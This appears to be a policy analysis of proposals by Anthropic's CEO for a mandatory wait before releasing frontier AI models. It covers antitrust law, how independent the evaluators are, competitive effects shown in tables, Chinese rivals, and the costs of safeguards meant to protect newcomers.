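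Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already carries out. Whereas The American Conservative fears that regulation will stifle newcomers, Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules instead of leaving them to the industry. Amodei partly meets Karpf's objection in his November essay, where he calls for binding law and, as thezvi quotes him, says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

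### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint promise to slow development as a limit on output. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

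A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court held, in effect, that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a very similar argument.

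The law is more lenient toward technical cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. AI companies could probably share reports of incidents, weaknesses in their models and ways to defend against attacks on the same basis. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some further protection to joint research, but generally not to promises that restrict members' separate research. A pacing agreement would contain such promises, though any company may slow down on its own.

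If Congress orders every frontier company to wait 75 days, the companies are obeying a law, not making an agreement, so Section 1 is no obstacle. They may also lobby together for such a law. Encouragement from officials, however, would not protect them. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Trump's signature on the Accord therefore wouldn't protect the signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

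Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leaders.

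Congress has considered narrower antitrust measures. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

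In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust specialists most often answered that companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department can already tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, so they could still sue a company that followed the department's advice.

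A binding rule is therefore the legally safest way to slow everyone down, but it gives the companies more reason to influence its terms.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Sacks described METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and The American Conservative offers no evidence that it does. The alleged financial tie is therefore indirect, although donors with shares in Anthropic could benefit from a favourable report.

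Erick Erickson's opinion piece in Townhall gets one of these links wrong. It says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn, another funder of AI safety groups, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several others. (Erickson also says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the piece and agreed with its conclusion. Claude's agreement is not evidence of Anthropic's motives.)

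A direct payment would be more worrying. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is accurate, Accenture could lose $200 million a year by upsetting Anthropic.

METR's conduct so far doesn't suggest that it protects Anthropic. When it reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, it also estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted critics to have that figure while it was calling for restraint. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so even an honest evaluator can depend on what the company lets it publish.

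Karpf is more concerned about careers than donors. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply to Anthropic, and may avoid offending it until then. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A law requiring embedded evaluators would remove that power but wouldn't raise the evaluators' pay.

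### Who would gain from a 75-day wait?

Suppose the wait is 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, and a follower is 120 days behind the leader. Suppose also that the wait delays the whole next generation of models by 75 days, that both companies otherwise progress at the same rate, and that the follower doesn't depend on the leader's work.

| Who must wait | Start | After one generation | After two | After three |
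|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader, losing 75 days each time | 120 days behind | 45 behind | 30 ahead | 105 ahead |
| Only the leader, losing 30 days each time | 120 days behind | 90 behind | 60 behind | 30 behind |
| Everyone near the frontier | 120 days behind | 120 behind | 120 behind | 120 behind |

If only the leader waits, the follower catches up before the end of the second generation, but if everyone waits, the order stays the same. No leader would choose the first rule for commercial reasons, though the second would suit it. Anthropic's own 14-day trial resembles neither rule, since a rival four months behind would need nine generations to catch up if it gained 14 days in each.

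The assumption that the wait delays the whole generation is probably wrong for now, because the company's researchers can carry on with its previous model and people still do much of the work. METR's estimate gives a rough upper limit on the loss. If Anthropic's speed of progress has doubled and 80 percent of the gain came from AI, then without AI's contribution it would still progress at 1.2 times its old speed, which is 60 percent of its current speed. It would then lose 30 days during the wait, as in the second row of the table. It should lose less than that, since it would still have its previous model. But the loss would approach 75 days if new models came to do nearly all the research, which is the situation the wait is designed for.

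The effect of Amodei's wait also depends on how the law defines a "much more capable" model. If it means more capable than the company's own earlier models, leaders and followers all wait. If it means more capable than the best model anyone has built, a follower can catch up with the leaders without waiting. The leading companies' models would then be closer in capability, which helps competition but may make each company less careful.

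A rule that slows the whole leading group could still help a newcomer join the leaders, though not overtake them. For example, the law might exempt a company that starts 300 days behind until it comes within 120 days of the leader. If the rule delays the leading group by 75 days each generation, the newcomer's lag falls to 225 days, then 150, then 75. After that, the newcomer faces the same delay as the leaders and catches up no further.

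The cost of keeping up might also rise more slowly. In the earlier illustration, the cost of staying ten months behind the leader rose 3.8-fold a year. If each generation took 255 days instead of 180 but needed the same increase in spending, that cost would rise only about 2.6-fold a year. The saving would disappear if the leaders used the extra time to buy more chips for the next training run. The leaders, who have more customers, would also have longer to sell each model before a better one appeared.

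If all the companies waited, their order would not stay completely fixed, because a company could still overtake another by having a better idea. The wait would preserve the leader's head start but would not guarantee the quality of its next model.

### Developers outside the rule

An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories in China. If each American generation is delayed by the full 75 days, a lead of nine months, the middle of Amodei's estimate, would be gone in four generations. At 30 days per generation, it would be gone in nine. The lead may already be smaller, since Kimi K3 was less than nine months behind when it appeared. Freedom Bunker reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, two months after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

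An American slowdown could also slow Chinese developers, since some of them apparently learn from American models through distillation. Amodei also wants to hold them back directly. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and strengthen measures against distillation and theft.

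These measures would make an American slowdown less risky, but they would also weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. American start-ups might lose access to future versions of the Chinese open-weight models they build on, which Freedom Bunker says can be up to 30 times cheaper to run. Defenders might lose access too. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, because Claude's safeguards prevented it from helping.

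### Safeguards for newcomers, and what they cost

Lawmakers could design a slowdown so that it protects the current leaders less, but every method has a cost.

| Safeguard | Benefit to newcomers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that begin only at frontier capability | Small developers avoid the expense | Exempt followers can soon build dangerous models |
| Publicly funded testing | A small company can afford to comply | Taxpayers pay, and a slow agency delays everyone |
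| Several licensed evaluators | No single evaluator can hold a company up | Companies may choose the most lenient |
| Expiry dates | Rules don't outlive their purpose | A rule may lapse when people need it most |
| Unchanged liability | Leaders can't escape lawsuits by passing audits | Newcomers face lawsuits as well as audits |
| Access to compute | Entrants can afford to train large models | High spending, and possibly a closer race |

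Limiting AI rules to frontier developers doesn't guarantee political support. A 2026 Utah bill covered only developers that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and its heaviest duties applied only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The White House still called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

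Public testing is fairly cheap. If ten developers each submitted three models a year and testing each model cost $5 million, the total would be $150 million a year. But the government also has to tell newcomers what it tests. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026) reports that in August the White House briefed leading companies on a framework for voluntary testing up to 30 days before release, and didn't plan to publish it. A company that wasn't invited can't prepare properly. An agency could publish its methods and keep only the test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

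Several states are creating a market for evaluators. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. A state could stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor by assigning one at random from those it has licensed. It could also answer Karpf's objection about pay, since a hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a small fraction of what the companies spend on research. The companies would object that each additional evaluator could leak their secrets.

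Expiry dates would prevent a repeat of the airline certificates, which protected their owners for forty years. If the waiting period ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, supporters would have to show that it had improved safety. But 41 senators could block its renewal without having to defend a vote to repeal it. Requiring the agency to justify each extension in public would be a weaker but less dangerous check.

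Access to compute would help newcomers most, but it is by far the most expensive safeguard. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. If final runs account for only a tenth of research compute, supporting three newcomers through one generation would cost around $42 billion. Lawmakers could instead require the large cloud companies to rent chips to newcomers on the same terms as to their own AI divisions, much as telephone companies once had to share their networks. That would cost taxpayers little, but cloud companies might build fewer data centres. Either policy could also bring new competitors close behind the leaders, so it would be safer if newcomers had to observe the same wait once they were that close.
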